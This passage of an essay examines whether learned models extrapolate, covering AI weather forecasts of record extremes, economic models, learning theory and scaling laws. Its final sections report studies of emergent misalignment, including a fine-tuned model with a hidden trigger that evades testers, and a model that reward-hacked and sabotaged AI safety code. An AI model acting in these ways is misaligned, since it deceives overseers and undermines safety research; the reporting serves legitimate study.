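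Over the whole of 2020, the learned models did better than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. On record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than every learned model for almost all lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it describes). The gap was widest for short lead times and narrowed beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar. This weakness barely affected the overall scores because heat records made up fewer than one in a thousand cases.

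The learned models predicted hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the forecasts behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. With a hard cap, a forecast for a day 5° above the old record would be at least 5° too low. The learned models also tended to make errors on the same events as each other. HRES's forecasts of record heat and wind were also somewhat too low, but by much less than the learned models', and its errors on cold records hardly grew with the margin.

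Zhang and colleagues conclude that physical principles allow HRES to extrapolate, whereas the networks essentially interpolate between past weather patterns.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the days on which a record fell can favour a model that predicts too many records. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Suppose a city's record is 40°, and the evidence gives tomorrow an 80% chance of a high of 38° and a 20% chance of a high of 42°. A forecaster who wants the smallest average squared error should predict the mean, 38.8°. Over many such days, the average squared error is 2.56 for this forecaster and 12.8 for one who always predicts 42°. But if only the record days count, the forecaster who always predicts 42° has no error, while the one who predicts the mean is 3.2° too low each time.

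Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which challenges the earlier result on these grounds. The paper compares several ways of scoring forecasts for 2022 from HRES and three learned models. When only the observed records were scored, HRES generally did best, as before. With a score that also penalises false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all the learned models at longer lead times, and the learned model Aurora was generally the best. The table shows why, combining results for forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

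| Records | Model | Actual records missed | Forecast records that did not happen | Forecast records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Heat | Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 |
| Cold | GraphCast | 70% | 37% | 0.48 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
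| Cold | Pangu-Weather | 94% | 43% | 0.10 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |
| Wind | Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |

HRES missed the fewest records of every kind. But it gave about one false alarm for every heat record that occurred, while Aurora gave about one for every nine.

The score that counts false alarms isn't neutral either. If the record is 40°, a forecast of 39° on a day that reaches 41° gets a one-point penalty, but a forecast of 41° on a day that reaches 39° gets a three-point penalty. Someone deciding whether to open cooling centres would probably want the opposite weighting, so neither ranking is correct for every purpose.

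Biegert and colleagues also assessed discrimination and calibration separately. A forecast has good *discrimination* if it reliably distinguishes more extreme weather from less extreme weather, and good *calibration* if its predicted values are right on average. A thermometer that always reads 5° too low discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. On record-breaking events, the four models had roughly similar discrimination, with Pangu-Weather the weakest, and most of the difference in their scores came from miscalibration. In an earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) recalibrated every model and found that learned models, particularly GraphCast and Fuxi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds.

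These findings are encouraging for anyone who can recalibrate the forecasts, but both papers fitted the corrections to the same outcomes they used for scoring. A forecaster who has to act before a record is broken doesn't yet know the outcome. They could estimate a correction from earlier records, but for a much larger record they would have to extrapolate the correction too.

It is also unsettled whether the models discriminate equally well. Zhang and colleagues had run a check that does count false alarms. They shifted each model's forecasts up or down by various amounts and measured the trade-off between catching more records and giving more false alarms. HRES had a better trade-off than the learned models for all three kinds of record. The two studies used different years and reference data, and partly different models, so either result could depend on those choices.

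### Missing physics or averaging

The learned models may fall short for a simpler reason than a lack of physics. A network trained on squared error learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes. In the example above, the mean is 38.8°, which is below the record, so the network would never forecast a record even if it had learned the exact chance of one. HRES instead calculates a single possible course of the weather, and a perfect model of that kind would forecast 42° one time in five.

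Biegert and colleagues use this difference to explain why the learned models forecast so few records, but it can't explain why they had larger errors than HRES on the days when a record fell. On those days, the forecaster who predicts the mean is 3.2° too low. The perfect simulation is right one time in five and 4° too low the rest of the time, so it is also 3.2° too low on average, and its average squared error is larger (12.8 compared with 10.2). HRES must have had some other advantage. For heat, it may have benefited from forecasting too many records. For cold and wind, it forecast about the right number, so either it had better information about the coming weather, or the learned models' forecasts were less extreme than even the correct mean, as they would be if the models had a cap.

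Some newer networks, including GenCast, generate many possible forecasts instead of predicting a mean, and are trained to get the range of outcomes right. Zhang and colleagues expect these probabilistic models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same data, but did not test them. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which also produces many forecasts, on tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind's model FGN forecast storm locations better for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared in 2025. But both FGN and GenCast still predicted peak winds that were too weak, so averaging probably doesn't fully explain such errors.

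The weak winds do not obviously come from a failure to learn physical relationships either. In real cyclones, stronger winds go with lower pressure at the centre. The models reproduced this relationship almost as closely as it appears in ECMWF's analyses, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84 compared with −0.88. The weak winds may come from the training data, because ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. The storms in both models still resembled ERA5's after further training on ECMWF's more detailed analyses.

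Better data seem to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a network also trained on a global database of past cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size had an average lead-time advantage of a day or more over leading operational models. Learned models therefore need not underestimate cyclone winds. But the tests mostly covered cyclones in general rather than storms stronger than any in the training data, so they are weak evidence about extrapolation.

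Other evidence suggests that an accurate weather network can lack important physics. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained networks to run the weather backwards. This is practically impossible with physical equations, because processes such as friction smooth out differences over time, and reversing them makes tiny errors grow very quickly. Yet a network could reconstruct large-scale pressure patterns with useful accuracy up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The networks also lacked the *butterfly effect*, the very fast growth of tiny disturbances that limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.

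Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere for which they had complete data. Networks trained on all the data showed rapid error growth like that of the equations, even though they were trained to minimize squared error. This is evidence against averaging as the main cause of the missing butterfly effect.

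A version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward in one-hour steps behaved more like a physical model than a version with 24-hour steps, but its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3. In the orbit experiments, the more accurate network was also the less Newtonian one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the usual weather networks learn how small processes affect large ones without inheriting the small processes' rapid error growth. This would explain how they can outperform physical models on ordinary days, but it is no reason to expect them to do so beyond their data.

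### A network that had never trained on strong cyclones

A more controlled way to test extrapolation is to remove extreme events from the training data and leave everything else the same. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with the learned model FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A "gray swan" is a physically possible event too rare to appear in the data.

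They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They trained one version of the network on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a third, they removed a quarter of the data at random but kept all the strong cyclones. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

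The first and third versions forecast these storms fairly well, though they predicted somewhat weaker storms than actually occurred. The version trained without strong cyclones failed. Its forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, which would have meant a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5. When the researchers started a forecast after a storm's pressure had fallen below the 988 hPa limit, the network predicted that the storm would weaken towards the strengths in the training data.

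All the versions trained on the same objective, so averaging can't explain the difference between them. The first version also wasn't just predicting strong storms everywhere, because the versions did about equally well on Category 1 and 2 storms. Their scores for global weather were also similar and so gave no sign of the failure.

The experiment also complicates the idea that the network failed for lack of physics. In a cyclone, the inward push from the pressure difference nearly balances the outward forces on the rotating air. This *gradient-wind balance* is

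g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where r is the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around it, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a number that depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. The balance held in the ERA5 data. Within about 200 km of the centre, it did not hold in the forecasts of either the version with strong cyclones or the version without them. The first version could therefore forecast Category 5 storms without obeying a basic physical relationship. What it had, and the other version lacked, was examples of strong storms. Sun and colleagues accordingly doubt that forcing the network to respect the balance would be enough to fix its forecasts.

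The study covers one type of extreme weather and one fairly old network, which the researchers chose partly because newer ones need much more computing power to train. They expect the result to hold for other learned weather models because those models learn in much the same way, but this needs testing.

### The Dubai rainfall

*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that a storm on 16 April 2024 brought 144 mm of rain to Dubai Airport, about as much as usually falls there in a year and a half. In ERA5, which averages over larger areas, the peak around the city was 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest 12-hour total for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Even so, GraphCast and another learned model, AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. Fuxi predicted only about 25 mm.

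In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) argue that GraphCast and AIFS had learned from similar storms elsewhere, even though they seem at first to have extrapolated well beyond their data. The Dubai storm was an extratropical cyclone, a type common outside the tropics. The training data included many such storms between 20° and 50° north with as much rain as the one in Dubai, and the wettest brought 126 mm in 12 hours. Sun and colleagues call learning from strong events in other places *translocation*, and reserve "extrapolation" for predicting stronger events from weaker ones.

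They tested their explanation by training GraphCast further on altered data. They capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in every similar storm outside the Dubai area and left the Dubai data unchanged. The altered model still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure for April 2024, and its global accuracy hardly changed, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm. If GraphCast had been extrapolating from Dubai's own weaker rains, changes to storms elsewhere should not have affected this forecast.

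This is strong evidence that GraphCast used what it had learned about other regions, but weaker evidence that it can't extrapolate. The altered data contained many powerful storms with rain capped at exactly 30 mm, so even a network that could extrapolate might reasonably have learned that such a limit exists. Removing the heavy storms, as in the cyclone experiment, would have been a fairer test, but retraining GraphCast from scratch would have been very expensive.

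Other results also make extrapolation seem unlikely. In the five wettest storms of this type between 2020 and 2023, more than 90 mm fell in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data contained wetter storms. The forecasts were too low partly because learned models tend to smooth out small-scale detail, and heavy rain is often very local. Sun and colleagues say this smoothing could have hidden some ability to extrapolate.

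Whether the forecast for Dubai lay outside the tested domain depends on how one defines the domain. Rainfall of 60 mm is far outside the range for Dubai but well inside the range for extratropical cyclones across the northern mid-latitudes, so under the broader definition only the location is new. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) notes that an event without precedent in one place may have precedents in the training data of a global model. Likewise, a temperature that breaks the record in Siberia may be ordinary in Spain, so Zhang and colleagues' test on record-breaking events includes both cases where networks could learn from other regions and cases where they could not.

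Transfer between regions is still an achievement, because the networks receive information about location and could have learned a separate rule for each place. FourCastNet also showed some transfer. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for the western Pacific only, the network could still predict that storms there would become very strong, and for 3 of the 13 storms it did about as well as the version trained on all the data.

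But this transfer works only between events with similar mechanisms. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong tropical cyclones was still trained on many extratropical storms with equally low pressure, but these did not help it forecast strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones get their energy mainly from the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses, while extratropical storms get theirs from temperature differences between air masses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Meteorologists can use this knowledge of mechanisms, as the toxicologists did when they compared rats with people, to judge when a network is likely to transfer what it has learned. They need it because the network's accuracy doesn't show whether two kinds of event have similar mechanisms.

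The Dubai storm was not a victory for learned models over theory, because ECMWF's physical model also forecast it quite accurately.

### Predicting how people value gambles

Economic theories are much less exact than atmospheric physics, so they are a useful test of whether even a rough theory helps with extrapolation. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compares how well two economic theories and two learning algorithms predict the value people place on gambles.

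In the experiments they used, people stated a gamble's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount of money that they considered as good as the gamble. For a 50% chance of winning $100, a cautious person might say $40. According to expected utility theory, the certainty equivalent c of a gamble that pays x with probability p and y otherwise satisfies

u(c) = p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y),

where u measures how much the person values each amount. The other theory, cumulative prospect theory, adds that people don't treat probabilities at face value, and typically give too much weight to small ones. Researchers estimate a few numbers in each theory from the data. The learning algorithms, a random forest and kernel regression, assume nothing about how people choose. They predict a new answer by averaging the answers to gambles that seem similar.

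When the training and test data came from the same group of people, the algorithms were slightly better for most groups. Andrews and colleagues then trained each method on some groups and tested it on another. They divided its error by the smallest error any of the methods could achieve when fitted directly to the new group, so the best possible score is 1. With the best and worst 5% of results left out, prospect theory scored between 1.02 and 2.62, and the random forest between 1.02 and 6.42. The random forest could transfer as well as prospect theory, but when it transferred badly, its error was often much larger.

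The theories' advantage came from cases where the gambles were different. When Andrews and colleagues compared only groups that had considered the same gambles, all the methods did about equally well, so the advantage was not due to the algorithms learning the quirks of particular people. This makes sense, because the theories describe how the value of a gamble depends on its prizes and probabilities, but not how groups of people differ.

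A random forest cannot predict values outside the range of its training data, a limit that Zhang and colleagues suspect weather networks have in a softer form. Its predictions are averages of answers in those data, so if nobody in them valued a gamble at more than $100, it will never predict more than $100, even for a gamble with a prize of $1,000. Prospect theory has no such limit. The limit may partly explain why the random forest's worst errors were so large.

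### What the theory adds

In these cases, theory helped most when the new conditions differed in a quantity that the theory describes. The equations in HRES relate temperature, pressure and wind. They are the same at record temperatures, and they would be the same if no Category 5 cyclone had ever occurred. But removing strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data made its forecasts of them fail. A network can make up for missing examples if it has the right ones from elsewhere, and it may then do better than the theory.

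Having a theory doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. HRES missed almost half of the heat records in 2022, and about two thirds of the records it forecast did not happen. Unlike the effective theories in particle physics, it also has no built-in estimate of how large its errors will be under unprecedented conditions. Forecasters trust it both for its equations and because ECMWF compares its forecasts with the actual weather every day and typically updates the model once or twice a year.

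Researchers could score all of these predictions afterwards. They learned that the weather networks underestimate records by comparing the forecasts with instrument measurements of new records. Those who disagreed about how to score the forecasts still had the same kind of measurements. A network that predicts a drug's effects over thirty years could have a similar cap on its predictions, and a good average score on known cases would not reveal it.

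## Could a theory of how networks learn justify the trust

A good theory of how networks learn might have let researchers predict, from the training data and method, that weather networks would underestimate record heat. Such a theory treats the network as the phenomenon to be explained, the way physics treats a pendulum. It would explain why training produces a particular network and not another, whereas interpretability describes the steps inside one finished network.

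Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory of how networks learn is starting to emerge, and suggest calling it *learning mechanics*. They are hopeful because researchers know exactly what goes into training and can record every weight at every step. The difficulty is that billions of weights influence each other. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* adds that a physicist's equations may not match the material they describe, whereas a network consists only of mathematics and code.

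Simon and colleagues point to five kinds of evidence:

- **Solvable cases.** If researchers remove the nonlinear steps from a network, they can often solve the equations of its training exactly. These simplified networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and real networks also tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones.
- **Simplifying limits.** The behaviour of a gas is easier to calculate if you assume infinitely many particles, and that of a network is easier to calculate if you assume that its layers are infinitely wide.
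- **Simple empirical laws.** A few overall quantities, such as a network's average error, follow simple formulas.
- **Settings that researchers can separate.** Developers choose many numbers before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. Theorists have worked out how some of these choices affect each other.
- **Universal phenomena.** Networks with different designs often perform about equally well and develop similar internal representations.

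A mature learning mechanics would predict the course of training, the network's internal representations, its final weights and its performance. It would mostly predict averages over many weights or inputs. Simon and colleagues want it to start from first principles, make exact predictions that experiments can refute, and specify where it breaks down. Effective theories in physics also specify where they break down.

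### A prediction about training

One of their examples starts from a calculation with a single weight. Training reduces the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. At each step, an algorithm called gradient descent moves the weights downhill on the loss. The *learning rate*, η, determines how far. Suppose the loss is ½sw², where w is the weight and s measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope is then sw, so one step changes the weight to

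w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the weight by −0.9, so the weight overshoots the minimum at zero but gets closer every time. With a curvature of 21, each step multiplies the weight by −1.1, so it swings further away each time. The boundary is at a curvature of 2 divided by the learning rate, which is 20 here.

A real network has many weights, and the curvature of its loss varies with direction. The largest curvature is called the *sharpness*. In experiments that Simon and colleagues describe, researchers trained three types of network to classify small photos, using all the training data at every step. At every learning rate η they tried, the sharpness rose during training until it reached about 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value.

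The value 2/η comes from the calculation with one weight, so nobody had to fit it to these networks. That calculation also implies that the weights should swing out of control above the boundary, but they don't. Theorists later explained this by including how the curvature changes from place to place. The swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. Predictions from this account closely match how the weights of real networks move. Nobody has yet explained quantitatively why the sharpness of realistic networks rises to begin with. Developers of large models also use more complicated training methods than this one.

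A second result supports extrapolation from small networks to large ones. With the usual setup, the best learning rate falls as a network's layers get wider, so developers have to search for it again at each size. Theorists studied infinitely wide networks and worked out how to scale the settings with width so that the network still learns new features. With that scaling, the best learning rate stays nearly constant. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues tuned the settings of a language model with 40 million weights and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as training the large model once.

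Theory supports this extrapolation, but the theory is incomplete. It applies to extremely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say it does not fully explain why the method already works so well at practical widths.

### Average loss or behaviour on unfamiliar tasks

The extrapolation in Yang's experiment was to a larger network, not to unfamiliar inputs. The same is true of most results in learning mechanics.

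| Result | What researchers can predict | Does it cover unfamiliar kinds of input? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of networks whose output depends linearly on their weights | Average error on new examples from a known source | No |
| Theory of networks without nonlinear steps | The order in which the network learns patterns | No |
| Sharpness near 2/η | How steeply the loss curves during training | No, it concerns the weights |
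| Learning-rate transfer | The best learning rate for a wider network | No, it concerns the training |
| Scaling laws | Average loss of a larger network | No, only data like those in the test set |
| Theory of image generators | Features of individual new images | Slightly |

The result about image generators comes closest to predicting individual answers. These networks turn random noise into pictures. Generators with different designs, trained on the same photos, produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise. Theorists can predict much of what the generators do by assuming they favour certain kinds of pattern, such as local ones. The pictures are new, but the noise is the same kind used in training.

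Simon and colleagues distinguish three levels of study, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics is the physics and interpretability is the biology. The psychology covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals, and they say learning mechanics is further from it than interpretability is. The psychology matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a model on a new task.

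They also list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within a decade. None is directly about predicting a network's answers on unfamiliar inputs, but the closest is whether training favours simple functions, in some precise sense of "simple". With a precise measure of simplicity, researchers could calculate whether a network is more likely to learn to recognise cats or to rely on the corner pixel. So far, theorists have made the idea precise only in very special cases. Nguyen similarly finds that existing theory does not specify in advance when a network will be reliable, and that there is no generally robust way to decide which inputs count as out-of-distribution.

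Learning mechanics could also help indirectly. Interpretability researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a fixed direction in a network's internal activity. A theory that derived this from the training process would show when the assumption holds. That would help researchers judge whether internal activity they learned to read on familiar inputs means the same thing on new ones.

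### Scaling laws are fitted formulas

The best-known regularities in the field are *scaling laws*, which relate a network's loss to the resources that went into training it. A common form is

L = L₀ + A / C^α,

where L is the loss on test data, C is the amount of computation used in training, and L₀ is a floor that no amount of computation would get below. Researchers find L₀, A and α by fitting the formula to networks they have already trained. In the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, α for computation was about 0.05 and there was no floor. Ten times as much computation then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89.

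Simon and colleagues acknowledge that, despite many proposals, nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines its exponent α. Scaling laws are therefore like the Titius–Bode law, or Balmer's formula before Bohr derived it. They might keep working for a long time, but no derivation shows where they stop working.

Scaling laws have worked well over large ranges of computation. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, released in 2023, it fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The law accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI also used models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict how well GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems.

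But other abilities were harder to predict. One test measured how well models could identify whether a bet had been a good decision, given the odds and the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse because they increasingly based their answers on the outcome. Extrapolating that trend would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, but it answered nearly every question correctly.

### The break of 2026

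On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of its *pretraining loss* in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Pachocki proposed that AI developers use this loss as a common measure of progress when they set safety standards.

To calculate the loss, you look up the probability that the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next in a test text, take the negative logarithm of each probability, and average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI again used its own code as the test text. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives approximate losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent unnamed model. This means the typical probability given to the right continuation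 rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Most of the improvement was recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead. If computation grows tenfold every year and the exponent α is 0.05, a loss of 1.00 falls to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71 over three years, so each fall is smaller than the last. The data therefore at first seem to refute the laws.

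However, a scaling law relates loss to computation for a fixed *recipe*, meaning the network's design, its data and the training method. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates. The loss could fall faster because computation grew faster or because the recipe improved, and neither would contradict the law. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computation on the horizontal axis, which would help to distinguish these two causes.

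gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, plausibly suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of research at once and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. This fits the record, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses although they were almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The figure of seven times therefore compares a period of catching up with one of almost no progress.

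A rough calculation shows that the explanation could work. If α is again 0.05, there is no floor, and the loss starts at 0.9, then a fall of 0.022 in a year requires about 1.6 times as much computation, and a fall of 0.156 requires about 45 times as much. Better recipes can supply part of that increase. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. At eight months, two years of saved-up research would be equivalent to an eightfold increase in computation, and OpenAI would then need less than six times as much actual computation. The true α for OpenAI's models could be different, so this shows only that the larger fall could have happened without any extraordinary change in the law.

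Other evidence confirms that recipes matter a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of recipes and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Two networks can therefore reach the same loss with very different amounts of computation, so each recipe needs its own curve.

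The break could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility, and that OpenAI says the test text was small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into pieces. Larger pieces are harder to guess, so the change could have hidden some progress in the earlier period. But it came about two years before the break, so it can't by itself explain the sudden fall in 2026.

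Most likely, the conditions of the scaling laws changed and the laws themselves still held. But if researchers can blame any surprise on a new recipe, the laws are hard to refute unless someone fixes the recipe and predicts the loss beforehand, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The laws also did not predict the change. Someone who had extended the earlier trend by a year would have expected a fall of about 0.02.

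Even when a recipe is fixed, people who test it only on small networks can misjudge it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements whose benefit grows with computation. In an example with invented numbers, a new design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient for a small model but 4 times as efficient for a model trained with 100,000 times more computation. A developer who compared the two designs only at small scale could easily reject the one that works much better at large scale.

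### Loss does not determine behaviour

Researchers who could predict the pretraining loss perfectly would still not know how the finished model behaves, because training has a second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that models learn to solve scientific problems and to be honest and harmless assistants in this second stage, and that the pretraining loss doesn't depend on what happens there. Kaplan, who led the work on scaling laws in 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers the loss an excellent research tool.

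Models with similar pretraining losses can differ in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but on a general measure of capability GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is slightly too strong, since OpenAI did predict GPT-4's score on programming problems by measuring smaller models on the same kind of problem. But that method can't be used for an ability that smaller models don't have, or for a task nobody has thought of testing.

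### Bacteriophages and rockets

Some researchers think people can learn a lot about future networks without a theory. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2022 that empirical findings about networks often carry over surprisingly far, even when larger networks develop new abilities. He cited adversarial examples, among other cases. These are inputs with tiny changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Researchers discovered them in 2013, and as far as Steinhardt knew, every later type of network had the same weakness, and the same partial remedy helped.

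He similarly predicted that if the training data are reasonably diverse and the network is very accurate on them, it should generalize to unfamiliar inputs in one of a small range of plausible ways. A network trained on American street signs might ignore the text on a French sign or treat the sign as a similar American one, but it won't do something random. A little extra information should then be enough to make the network follow the intended rule.

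Steinhardt himself warns against basing this optimism on physics, where experiments on Earth have revealed laws that hold in distant galaxies. Physical laws have fundamental symmetries, such as being the same everywhere, and there is no reason to expect these in machine learning. He prefers a comparison with biology. In the mid-20th century, scientists known as the phage group studied bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, because they were the simplest system available. Some biologists doubted that anything so simple could teach them about complex organisms, but the work led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, which became the basis of genetic engineering. Later research on bacteria also revealed how genes are switched on and off in more complex organisms.

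One objection is that viruses, bacteria and people share a genetic system. Steinhardt replies that this is clear mainly in hindsight, and that shared ancestry doesn't guarantee shared details. Networks also have something like a common ancestry, since developers train nearly all of them by gradient descent and many on the same human text. This is a reason to expect some findings to carry over between networks, but a weaker one if developers change the training method.

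One of Steinhardt's readers raised a harder objection. The phage group already knew a lot about people and other complex organisms, so they could judge which findings were likely to apply to those organisms. Aliens who studied gut bacteria to learn about the intelligent creatures on Earth, without ever having seen them, might conclude that people reproduce by splitting in two. Researchers who study today's networks to learn about much more capable ones are arguably closer to the aliens. This is the extrapolator's circle again, because the researchers have many correct findings but no way to tell which will hold for the more capable networks.

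Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) goes further, arguing that theory has to come first. It is set in a world where people build rockets but haven't discovered Newton's mechanics. A researcher there is trying to work out how fast a cannonball would have to travel to circle an Earth with no atmosphere. A sceptic finds this pointless, since nobody plans to fire cannonballs around the Earth, and thinks engineers should build rockets and correct their course as problems arise. The researcher answers that nobody knows where to aim even a perfectly working rocket to reach the Moon, and that aiming at the Moon's current position in the sky won't work. She thinks people are still confused about the basic question, and that more experience with engines won't fix that.

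The history of engineering doesn't clearly support either side. Simon and colleagues note that steam engines came before thermodynamics and that aeroplanes helped motivate the theory of flight. But engineers could examine a failed engine and build a better one, so Yudkowsky's analogy is most convincing where a first failure would be disastrous or go unnoticed. Steinhardt partly agrees. He thinks both experiments and conceptual arguments are necessary, and that measurements would be unreliable if a much smarter AI were deliberately trying to mislead the people taking them.

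### A side effect that experts did not foresee

Both views raise the question of how well researchers can currently predict changes in a model's behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were clearly harmful or hostile. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. Their January 2026 paper in *Nature* reported rates of up to 50% in some models.

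Comparison models trained on secure code didn't show this effect. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough, and the effect seemed to depend on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. It gave bad answers to the unrelated questions about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A tester who didn't know about the trigger would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

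Before publishing, the researchers asked other experts how surprising they would find each result on a list of possible ones. The experts reportedly did not expect the actual results. Learning mechanics would not have helped much either, because it predicts a model's average loss on code, not how the model answers questions on other subjects.

This result counts against Steinhardt's claim less than one might think. The training data were not diverse, so they did not meet his conditions. The model also seems to have learned a simple rule, roughly "act like a bad assistant", rather than behaving randomly or learning the narrower rule "write insecure code". But people recognised that rule as a natural one only after seeing the result.

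Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for the reason in a 2026 follow-up. They found that a model can learn to give bad answers on only one subject, but they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The general solution achieved a lower loss than this narrow one, and small disturbances to the model damaged it less, which would help explain why ordinary training favours it. Simon and colleagues would like to derive this kind of inductive bias from first principles, but so far researchers have only measured it after training both versions.

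The comparison with the security class also led to a correct prediction about a rather different experiment. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Its behaviour also became worse in other ways, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research. If the harm came from what the cheating implied, then telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable should reduce the harm. When the researchers tried this, the model still cheated, but the other bad behaviour largely disappeared.

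### Forecasting a change from the training data

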